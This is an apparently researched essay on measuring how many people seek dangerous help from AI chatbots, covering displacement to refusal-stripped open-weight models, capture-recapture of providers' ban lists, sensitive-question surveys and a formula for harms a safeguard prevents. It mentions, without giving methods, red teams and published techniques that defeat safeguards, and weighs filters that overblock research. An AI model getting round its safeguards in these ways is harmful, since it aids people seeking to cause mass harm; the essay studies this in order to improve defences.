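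People also publish copies of open-weight language models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, often on the same sites as the originals. A small one runs on an ordinary computer, where no company can see the prompts or block the user. The largest need hardware that few individuals own, but a business could host one and sell access to anyone.

These models generally trail the best closed ones, so a displaced user may get worse help. This may not matter for a fake nude, because a less realistic image can still humiliate the victim, but a mistake in instructions for growing a pathogen could make the attempt fail. So even if every refused request moves elsewhere, people might still be less able to cause harm.

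### When blocking one route is enough

If nearly everyone who wants dangerous help can get it elsewhere, a strict safeguard mainly sends users to competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some AI companies' safety frameworks include a version of this argument. They let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection. The reasoning is that people could already get the help from the competitor, so the change would add little risk.

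That reasoning assumes almost complete displacement. GovAI points out that total risk would stay the same only if it didn't grow with the number of people using the less protected models, and if people couldn't do more harm by combining two models than by using either one. Companies may also lack the information to judge a competitor's model, and a series of small increases in risk could add up. If even 30% of refused users now give up, a company that drops its safeguard may give those people help they would never have obtained otherwise.

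Research on crime gives some reason to think that many people do give up. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks and street lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 comparisons, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected places or targets, in 27%. The 26% is a share of comparisons, not of crimes, and researchers can miss displacement that spreads over a wide area. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that blocked offenders always go elsewhere.

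A small obstacle can reduce a crime without shifting much of it to an obvious substitute. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief without one was likely to attract the police. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) report in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Even if every additional car thief would otherwise have stolen a motorcycle, displacement to cars would account for about 6% of the fall.

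Britain gradually replaced its toxic household gas with a much safer kind in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the people who would have used the old gas to kill themselves do not seem to have died by another method, though one might expect people in such distress to find one. According to *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988), annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Annual suicides by household gas fell by about 2,350, while those by all other methods rose by only about 320. Other changes over those 12 years may also have affected the totals.

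The usual explanation is that many suicidal crises pass quickly, so a delay can save a life. Some dangerous requests to AI may be equally impulsive. A person who wants to humiliate a former partner after an argument may have calmed down by the next day, but a group that has spent months planning a poisoning is less likely to give up because a chatbot refused one question.

Switching chatbots also takes less effort than moving to another district. A burglar who moves has to learn new streets and risks being caught there, whereas a chatbot user can paste the same prompt into another website. The next model may well answer, and running an open-weight model leaves no record for the police or the company to find. These differences make displacement more likely, as does the fact that one skilled person can easily serve many others.

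But many users never look for an alternative. Some only want to satisfy their curiosity, and others don't know that unrestricted models exist or don't trust an unfamiliar website with an incriminating question. A refusal might discourage users from trying other chatbots if they assume all chatbots refuse or report such requests. And if only the strongest closed models can give competent help with a task, a user who finds another model that complies may still not get what they need.

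Displacement is therefore likely to vary greatly between users, so a single percentage could be misleading. In the earlier invented example, 960 of the 1,000 refused users are casual and 40 are determined. If 5% of the casual users and 70% of the determined ones took their requests elsewhere, 76 people would move. The provider could truthfully report that more than 92% of refused users did not go to another source, even though 28 of the 40 determined users did.

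## Estimating the people no provider's records show

When a banned user moves to another company's chatbot, the second company may detect the same misuse. Comparing the two companies' records could help estimate how many people neither has detected. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the fish in one catch, release them, and estimate the population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Public health researchers similarly compare lists from clinics and the police to estimate how many people use illegal drugs.

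Suppose that in one year provider A identifies 400 people who sought help with malware, provider B identifies 300, and 30 people are on both lists. A identified 30 of B's 300, or 10%. If it identified the same share of all such people, its 400 are 10% of the total:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 30 = 4,000

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The lists contain 670 different people, so the formula implies that another 3,330 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, since an overlap of 20 or 40 would not be surprising and would give totals of 6,000 or 3,000.

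The lists must contain people who did the same kind of thing, so published ban totals are no use here.

### Why the overlap misleads

*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives three standard assumptions: the population doesn't change during the study, the analyst can link records of the same person, and everyone has the same chance of being on a given list. The simple formula also requires independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.

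Bans violate independence if they push people from A to B. Suppose B identifies 30 people who came only because A had banned them. If B's reviewers can handle only 300 cases a year, its list stays at 300, the overlap rises to 60, and the estimate falls to 2,000, although the number of misusers has not changed. If the 30 were added to B's usual 300, the estimate would be 2,200. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such people "precaptured". Counting them in the overlap is like moving fish from the first net into the second catch, which gives no information about how many are left in the sea.

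Separate user groups have the opposite effect. Suppose that 2,000 of the 4,000 misusers are programmers who mostly use A, and the other 2,000 are fraudsters who mostly use B. A identifies 15% of the programmers and 5% of the fraudsters, while B identifies 2.5% and 12.5%. The lists still contain 400 and 300 people, but only 20 are on both, so the estimate rises to 6,000. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total, provided the companies can tell programmers from fraudsters. If the two companies had no users in common, the lists would not overlap and the formula would give no answer.

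Some people are also easier for every provider to identify. Suppose 1,000 of the misusers are careless, and A identifies 25% of them and B 22.5%. The other 3,000 disguise their requests, and A identifies 5% of them and B 2.5%.

| Situation, with 4,000 misusers in each case | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent chances | 30 | 4,000 |
| Bans push people from A to B | 60 | 2,000 |
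| Each provider has its own kind of user | 20 | 6,000 |
| Careless users are easier to catch everywhere | 60 | 2,000 |

An analyst who saw an overlap of 60 couldn't tell whether it came from displacement, careless users, or a true population of 2,000. Several of these could also occur at once and partly cancel out. The number of people whose disguises neither company can recognise has no effect on the estimate.

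### Three or more lists

A third list gives the analyst some information about dependence between the other two. Three lists divide the people on them into seven groups: those on all three, those on each of the three pairs, and those on only one. Analysts usually fit a log-linear model to the seven counts:

log(expected count) = constant + a term for each list + a term for each pair of lists

A positive term for a pair means more people are on both lists than chance would produce. The model then predicts the missing eighth count, the number of people on no list. A complete model would also need a term for all three lists together, but seven counts are too few to estimate eight numbers, so the analyst has to leave out a term, by convention the three-way one.

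Jones and colleagues tested this convention on records of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine between April 2009 and March 2010. Lists of people in drug treatment, arrested for possession, or on probation contained 192,551 individuals. Four models, each with a different assumption, fitted the counts perfectly.

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
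| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| No three-way term (the convention) | 927,000 |

Readers can check the second estimate by hand. Among people not in treatment, 4,491 were only on the arrest list, 14,038 were only on the probation list, and 349 were on both. The number on no list is therefore 4,491 × 14,038 / 349, or about 180,600. Adding the 192,551 known users gives the total.

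The conventional model's figure of 927,000 would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. That is more than three times the previously published estimate, and experts consider it infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting model's estimate to 1.6 million.

Referrals are one likely reason for these failures, because courts put arrested users on probation and the criminal justice system sends people to treatment. Jones and colleagues simulated two populations of 200,000 people with known referrals between lists. The conventional model estimated 173,800 people in the first and 306,500 in the second, which also had other kinds of dependence. So although displacement between two providers makes the simple formula's estimate too low, an analyst with three lists can't assume the error will be in that direction.

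*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that analysts shouldn't estimate a population's size unless they can justify the assumption behind the estimate. Every such estimate relies on an assumption that the data can't test, and models that fit the data equally well can give estimates that differ without limit.

In *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015) estimated how many people inject drugs in Bristol. They had 2,450 names from treatment services, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team. Five models fitted equally well but gave totals from 2,740 to 6,890. To improve the estimate, the researchers removed direct referrals and long-term patients from the treatment list and allowed for age, sex and unstable housing. They also used a separate source, the number of drug deaths in the city,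 which implies a certain number of injectors if their death rate is known. Their final estimate was 2,770, with an interval from 2,570 to 3,110.

AI companies could copy part of this. If most of the 60 people on both lists first appeared at B within days of a ban from A, displacement probably explains much of the overlap. But the Bristol lists contained nearly nine-tenths of the estimated population, while the 670 people in the invented example make up only a sixth. The smaller the share of the population on the lists, the more the estimate depends on the model. There is also no obvious equivalent of the death records for people who ask chatbots about toxins.

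### Matching people across companies

Drug researchers can usually link records because official lists contain reliable details. Raag, Vorobjov and Uusküla (2019), in *Prevalence of injecting drug use in Estonia 2010–2015*, matched death, health insurance and police records using sex, date of birth and initials. An AI company may have only an email address, a phone number and a payment card, which are easier to change, so companies are most likely to miss matches among careful users. If A and B failed to recognise half of the 30 people they shared, the estimate would double to 8,000.

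False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 100 of the 400 people on A's list were toxicologists or students who never appeared on B's, removing them would lower the estimate from 4,000 to 3,000. Raag and colleagues adjusted their police data for a similar problem, known as over-coverage.

If two companies swapped lists, each would learn the names of people the other suspects of misuse, perhaps wrongly. The two-list formula needs only the number of people on both lists, and cryptographic protocols for private set intersection can calculate it without revealing the names. Exchanging scrambled email addresses is less safe, because a company could scramble its own customers' addresses in the same way and look for matches. Even the number alone can leak information. If A submits a list with only one real person on it and the count is one, A learns that B suspects that person too. An independent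 body would therefore have to check the lists first. Adjusting for displacement would also require ban dates, which would reveal more about the people listed.

The companies can already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, this can include "potential threat actors", and firms have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that these three companies also use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

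Neither account mentions comparing lists of banned users to estimate how many people misuse AI. Capture-recapture requires complete lists compiled under the same definition, not just the few good leads needed to track one suspected attacker across services. The law may also be an obstacle. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that ambiguity about what companies may share can undermine their efforts.

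### Asking people who never ask a chatbot

Comparing lists can't account for people who never send a request, because they can't appear on any list. Surveys can reach some of them, but respondents may not admit to something illegal or shameful. Two techniques let people answer without revealing to the researcher whether they did it.

In randomised response, which dates from 1965, chance decides who answers the question. Suppose 1,000 people each roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must say "yes", anyone who rolls a six must say "no", and the rest answer truthfully whether they have used AI to make a fake nude of someone they know. A "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it. If 200 people say "yes", the true share is

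(share saying yes − share forced to say yes) / share answering truthfully = (0.200 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 5%

The noise from the die raises the 95% margin of error to about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

A list experiment asks people only how many statements on a list are true of them. One random group sees three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.30 and 1.36, about 6% of people have done the sensitive thing. As *Hidden Topics* (2026) notes, this works only if people report the total honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others.

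Researchers have often used indirect survey methods to study students' use of AI to cheat. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) found almost three times as much cheating in Vietnam with a list experiment as with a direct question. Another indirect survey, published in May 2026, used spring 2024 data from more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, according to Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley. The lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, calls the figures conservative because students had to recognise that they were breaking the rules.

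Hiding each person's answer doesn't always clearly change the estimate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment put the figure at 14.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, which includes the direct figure.

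The researchers also had the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific users, 68.4% of whom had used it for a study at least once. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63% of the people surveyed. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the 408 and nobody else ever used AI for a study, the true share would be about 43%, three times the list experiment's estimate.

Part of this gap may come from the classifier that Sehgal and colleagues used to find AI help in the histories. The average person in the sample had completed about 1,750 studies, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one study in 1,000 would produce nearly two false alarms per person. Some respondents may also have forgotten using AI once, years earlier. Still, the result suggests that two survey methods can agree and both be wrong.

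The best way to check is to ask about something the researcher already knows. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) let about 6,000 online workers play dice games for a $2 bonus they could easily get by lying. In one version, players had to predict a roll and keep the prediction to themselves. Only a sixth of the predictions should have been right by chance, so the researchers could calculate that about 25% of players had cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and randomised response with forced answers did no better.

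With a newer variant, the crosswise model, almost 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating. Respondents see the sensitive question alongside a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same. But the method also counted about 11% of honest players as cheaters, probably because some people misread the instructions. An error of that size is a problem when 25% of people have cheated, but if the true figure were 0.1%, it would make the estimate about 100 times too high.

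Surveys of AI misuse outside education have mostly asked people directly. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey that asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, 8% of teenagers said they had made sexual content with AI, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. That wording would also cover pictures of imaginary people. Questions about past behaviour also miss latent demand from people who would have made such images if their chatbot had agreed. A survey could ask people whether they would have made them, but people are poor judges of what they would do, and answering honestly is no easier.

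### When the true number is tiny

Surveys can be useful for measuring misuse that several people in a hundred engage in, but with biological weapons, false reports would far outnumber true ones. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an online survey of 11,114 American adults recruited through methods such as advertising. In that survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said "yes" to at least one of four questions for which the true answer was almost certainly "no". In an earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

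Suppose one adult in 100,000 would seek help with making a pathogen. A survey the size of Mercer's would probably include none of them. If one respondent in 1,000 ticked "yes" carelessly, the survey would record 11 false cases. Scaling up to 260 million American adults would then give an estimate of 260,000 people, when the true number would be 2,600.

Removing careless respondents helps, but not nearly enough. When Mercer dropped everyone who failed a trap question, the share answering "yes" to at least ten of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%. That 1% is still a thousand times the rate of would-be pathogen makers in the example. Recruiting people at random by post gives more accurate answers. An opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. But someone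 planning an attack would presumably lie or decline to take part, so a survey could miss all such people even if every respondent answered carefully.

A list experiment would need about 98 billion respondents, about 12 times the world's population, to get the margin of error down to one in 100,000. This assumes that individual totals typically vary by about 0.8 statements.

Comparing providers' lists fails too. Suppose that 20 people are seeking biological weapons, and that A and B each independently identify two of them. Four times out of five, the lists have nobody in common and the formula gives no answer. If the lists share one person, the estimate is four, and if they share two, it is two, so no overlap gives an estimate near 20.

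Court files, official inquiries and investigators' accounts of past plots are the main alternative source on people who appear in no provider's records. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, failed, and then killed people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Its history shows what a determined group with money and trained scientists attempted and where it got stuck, which helps a provider decide which requests deserve the closest attention. Case records also set a minimum for the number of plots and can show that an estimate is far too high. If 260,000 Americans were seeking pathogens, investigators would surely have found a far larger number of serious attempts than they have.

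Estimating the total number of plots from known cases would require knowing what share of plots come to light, and secret plots that failed early are the least likely to be discovered. The older records also come from a time when a would-be attacker had to find an expert or become one. Someone who dropped the idea in 1995 for lack of training would not appear in those records, but a similar person today might well ask a chatbot.

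## Estimating what a safeguard prevents and reporting the result

Even an exact count of the people who want dangerous help would not show how much harm a safeguard prevents. Many of them would fail no matter how much a chatbot helped them, and some of those it refuses will get help elsewhere and succeed. A provider that blocks 900 people who want to break into company networks may have prevented hundreds of break-ins or almost none.

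### From people blocked to successes prevented

The number of successes a safeguard prevents is the number that would happen without it minus the number that happen with it. The calculation needs five inputs:

- *N*, the number of people who would seek the help if the safeguard didn't exist
- *b*, the share of them the safeguard blocks
- *p*₀, the chance that someone succeeds with this system's help
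- *s*, the share of blocked people who go elsewhere
- *p*₁, the chance that they succeed there

Without the safeguard, *N* × *p*₀ people succeed. With it, *N* × (1 − *b*) people still get the help and succeed at the same rate, while *N* × *b* × *s* people go elsewhere and succeed at the rate *p*₁. Subtracting the second total from the first gives

prevented successes = *N* × *b* × (*p*₀ − *s* × *p*₁)

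Suppose 1,000 people want help with a break-in, the safeguard blocks 90% of them, and 10% of those the system helps succeed. Half of the blocked people go elsewhere, and 6% of that half succeed. Without the safeguard, 100 people would succeed. With it, 10 of the 100 people who get through succeed, as do 27 of the 450 who go elsewhere, for a total of 37. The safeguard therefore prevents 63 successes by blocking 900 people.

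"Elsewhere" includes textbooks, search engines and forums as well as other AI models. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison when they define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. If a model gives excellent instructions for something anyone can find with a search engine, *p*₀ is high, but *p*₁ is almost as high.

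The share blocked, *b*, is a share of people, and a provider that uses the share of requests refused instead will overestimate it. Suppose a system refuses 90% of requests and each attempt is independent. If everyone tries three times, 27% of users will get an answer, so *b* is 73% and the safeguard prevents 51 successes. If everyone tries ten times, *b* falls to 35% and the safeguard prevents 24. People who never ask because they expect a refusal belong in *N* and count as blocked.

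Averages can mislead here too. In the earlier example, 5% of the 960 casual users and 70% of the 40 determined users go elsewhere after a refusal. Suppose casual users have a 1% chance of success with the system and 0.5% elsewhere, while determined users have chances of 50% and 40%. If the safeguard blocks 90% of each group, it prevents about 16 successes. Using averages for all 1,000 people in the formula gives 25, because the averages don't reflect that the people most likely to leave are also the most likely to succeed afterwards. Calculating each group separately avoids this error.

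### Changing the inputs

The table shows what happens to the 63 prevented successes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Prevented if halved | Prevented if doubled | Value at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People seeking help (*N*) | 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 0 |
| Share blocked (*b*) | 90% | 32 | 70 (at the maximum of 100%) | 0% |
| Success with this system (*p*₀) | 10% | 18 | 153 | 3% |
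| Share going elsewhere (*s*) | 50% | 77 | 36 | None |
| Success elsewhere (*p*₁) | 6% | 77 | 36 | 20% |

Even if everyone went elsewhere, the safeguard would prevent 36 successes, because the alternative in this example is worse than the blocked system. The effect can reach zero only if the alternative is at least as good. If the alternative is much better, the effect is negative, and the safeguard causes harm by sending people to a more helpful source.

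That may be possible for some crimes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested how much AI models help with fraud and found that open-weight models without safeguards gave noticeably more assistance than safety-aligned systems, so a provider shouldn't assume *p*₁ is low. But the formula requires a comparison with the same safety-aligned systems with their safeguards off, and the finding doesn't show that open-weight models would give more help than those. UK AISI also found that the models it tested offered only limited practical help with fraud, so a safeguard against it may have little to prevent.

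The methods so far can supply some of these inputs. Corrected counts and estimates of missing attempts give a wide range for *N*. Tests with planted requests help estimate *b*, and studies of displacement give a rough idea of *s*. No usage log contains *p*₀ or *p*₁, because the provider rarely learns whether anyone succeeded.

Experiments that compare people with and without a model's help come closest to measuring what a safeguard prevents. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. But these are scores for written plans, and every plan contained critical failures, so the 63% is weak evidence about the chance of producing a weapon.

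When all five inputs are uncertain, the result can vary widely. Suppose the provider knows only that *N* is between 500 and 2,000, *b* between 80% and 95%, *p*₀ between 5% and 15%, *s* between 30% and 70%, and *p*₁ between 3% and 9%. The safeguard prevents 268 successes under the most favourable combination of these values and adds about 25 under the least favourable.

### Attempt rates in published risk arguments

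Published risk assessments need a figure for how many people will try to cause harm, or at least an opinion about it. None of the three discussed here takes either from usage logs.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. In this example, the developer pays a red team to get around the safeguards and measures how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It separately measures how much time bans would add.

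The developer then estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that long. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The added risk from the AI system is

added risk = *a* × *D* × [average of *p*(*t*) with the protected system − average of *p*(*t*) without the system]

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The averages run over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. (The paper's equation for the risk without the system prints the symbol for the unprotected system, apparently by mistake.)

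Suppose a plan requires 40 answers and an attacker can use two a day. Getting them all takes 20 days with an unprotected system, or 50 if getting round the safeguards adds 30 days. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and half of them would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 50. If one in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds, the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year without safeguards and 0.15 with them. If the expected number would be 0.05 a year without the system at all, the protected system adds 0.10 a year.

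Every result in this calculation scales with *a*. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected system adds one success a year, which could easily turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. Yet threat experts estimate *a* by judgement, while the developer puts great effort into measuring how long it takes to get round the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is fixed, so their model leaves out people whom the safeguards deter from trying and people whom a capable chatbot encourages to try. This affects their emergency plan. In one simulation, somebody publishes a method that completely defeats the safeguards. Risk then takes three months to cross the threshold, which gives the developer time to respond within one month. If news of the method also prompted more people to try, the developer would have less time.

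*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six quantities to estimate the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The first four quantities differ between people with laboratory biology PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

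| Quantity | Estimate without advanced AI help | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Mostly US statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Chance of making a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | Expert judgement, allowing for how soon people give up |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles | 65%; 26%; 26% | Past plots, other crimes and a survey |
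| People who would try each year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | Past plots, other violence and judgement |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Literature and private conversations with experts |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics |

The simulations based on these estimates give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Righetti then supposes that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. With no safeguards, the annual chance rises to about 1%, and the average rises to 14,000 deaths a year. A safeguard that stopped 90% of the additional risk would prevent about 10,800 deaths a year on average, or fewer if attackers could get similar help elsewhere.

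The attempt rate is among the weakest of the six estimates. For science graduates, the historical record of plots with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. If attempts were as common as publicly known plots to assassinate US presidents, the rate would be about 0.1. Some forecasters Righetti surveyed gave rates as high as 100, which Righetti considers unreasonable. The final estimate is 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Expected deaths from this group's attacks are proportional to the attempt rate, so they would also vary by a factor of 100.

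Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in the three groups, they imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, most of which would fail in the laboratory. A provider could not measure such a small number from its own logs. It could rule out much higher numbers, but only if its detectors would recognise nearly all the people making such attempts.

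The attempt rate also interacts with the others. When Righetti raised the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% and changed nothing else, average deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, left the figure below 33,000. Raising both pushed it above 100,000. The two rates may well rise together, since people are more likely to try something they think will work. Righetti doubles the graduates' attempt rate in the AI scenario for this reason.

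Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave similar central estimates, with average deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't read Righetti's figures and reasoning first.

In its February report, Anthropic cites Righetti's analysis but gives no number of attempts. It argues that a pandemic would be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". It judges its models' contribution to the risk to be "very low but not negligible", mainly because an attacker would need months of help, and few methods reliably defeat its filters. Anthropic had expected such methods to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, and says it knew of no public ones in more than six months. Methods that testers found privately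 took longer to fix than it had hoped.

This argument doesn't depend on attempts being rare, which is a strength. But it includes no figure for attempts, so a reader who thinks they are ten times as common as Anthropic does can't work out whether the risk would still be very low. Anthropic says it would consider a significant change in the number of potential attackers, but the report doesn't explain how it would notice one. Anthropic also gives less priority than before to monitoring conversations after the fact, because it found the results hard to act on. Such monitoring can catch what a fast filter misses, so it could have improved the estimate of *b*.

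### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Many specialists doubt that numerical estimates of terrorism are useful. Righetti acknowledges that experts with similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, and that checking forecasts of such rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy. A precise-looking figure may also make what is mostly a guess seem authoritative. If an estimate ranges from 25 extra successes to 268 prevented, a company could use it to defend almost any decision.

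Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution could mean "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

Some decisions don't depend on the most uncertain input, which here is *N*, the number of people who want the help. Suppose a provider can afford either the filter from the first example or an identity check. The check blocks 60% of people, and 20% of those it blocks go elsewhere. For every 1,000 people seeking help, the filter prevents 63 successes and the check prevents 53. Both figures scale with *N*, so the filter prevents more successes whether 100 people want the help or 100,000.

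The ranking depends on displacement, because the identity check becomes the better choice if more than about 69% of the people the filter blocks go elsewhere. The provider therefore needs to find out only whether *s* is above or below 69%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly, and does not need to estimate *N*. This comparison works only if both safeguards apply to the same people.

The provider needs an estimate of *N* to decide whether a safeguard does more good than harm. A filter that wrongly refuses 10,000 students may be worthwhile if it prevents 63 break-ins, but probably not if it prevents one. The wide range makes this decision difficult, and the provider should say so instead of choosing a convenient point within it.

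### Low demand and catastrophic harm

A low estimate of demand can justify weaker protection when each success does limited damage and the provider can restore the safeguard if the estimate proves wrong. Neither condition holds for a pandemic. Suppose only three people a year try to start one, and a safeguard lowers each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If each pandemic would kill 2.5 million people, the safeguard would still prevent 7,500 deaths a year on average.

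Uncertainty about demand strengthens the case for caution. If a provider thinks there is a 90% chance that one person wants such help and a 10% chance that 100 people do, the most likely number is one but the average is about 11. Because expected harm depends on the average, a provider that plans for the most likely number would underestimate expected harm by a factor of about 11.

The estimate may also be low because of the safeguard, since removing it could draw in people who now stay away. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. An attempt rate from a time when nearly everyone failed becomes a worse guide to the future as models improve.

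When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and the difficulty of telling dangerous work from ordinary research. It did not cite a count of dangerous requests. These are reasonable grounds for temporarily restricting a new model. But strict filters also delay useful research, and a provider that never had to weigh that delay could defend blocking biology indefinitely. In February, Anthropic had given the harm to beneficial life sciences research as a reason for not extending its filters to everything that might help with novel weapons.

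### What a credible report discloses

Readers can judge an estimate only if the provider explains its method. The table gives an invented example of what a report might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | People, with separate counts of accounts and requests |
| Harm | Requests for usable help with breaking into a network |
| Population and period | App users, July to September 2026, excluding business customers |
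| Coverage | The detector ran on 97% of this traffic |
| Detector error | Catches 60–80% of planted requests and wrongly flags 3–6 in every 10,000 harmless conversations |
| Policy changes | New filter on 12 August; one detector re-run over the whole period |
| Assumptions | 30–70% of blocked people go elsewhere |
| Range | 500–2,000 people; between 25 extra successes and 268 prevented |

A report should say which traffic its logs cover, since some may go unlogged, as The Next Web reported of Anthropic's contractor platforms. It should also say whether it includes users allowed to bypass the filters. In February, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 such exemptions. It had also given them to a few hundred other users, in addition to government customers with security clearances.

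Reports need to date policy changes because filters change often. Anthropic says it has repeatedly changed its filters to make them cheaper and harder to defeat. Reports also go out of date quickly. Zvi points out that Anthropic's August risk report covers events only up to 15 July.

A provider should separate what it measured from what it assumed, and show how the result changes without a given assumption. Worst-case bounds are a natural starting point, since they show how far the data alone narrow the range.

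Some of this information could help attackers. If a provider reveals that its detector misses 60% of requests disguised as vaccine research, attackers learn which disguise to use. The provider could instead publish the overall error rate and give the breakdown by disguise to an auditor or a government body. Righetti similarly leaves out details of how likely particular viruses are to cause an epidemic and offers them to some decision-makers. Anthropic has removed several passages from its published risk report for public safety reasons, so readers cannot check what those passages say.

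Small counts can also expose individuals. A report that one user in a small country asked about ricin in May might let a journalist or relative identify that user. Reporting "fewer than ten" instead of the exact count helps, but readers may be able to work out the hidden number by subtracting the other counts from the total.

Companies also have reasons to prefer flattering figures. A company can present a rise in blocked requests as evidence that its safeguard works, or a fall as evidence that its product is safe. Choosing its measures in advance and publishing the same ones every time would make this harder. Clymer and colleagues recommend that members of the red team hold no shares in the developer. That rule would also make sense for the people who estimate the number of attackers.

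Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed or tolerated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a different part of Anthropic's February report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. But METR was reviewing an argument, and reviewers checking an estimate of demand would also need access to the conversations.

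### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

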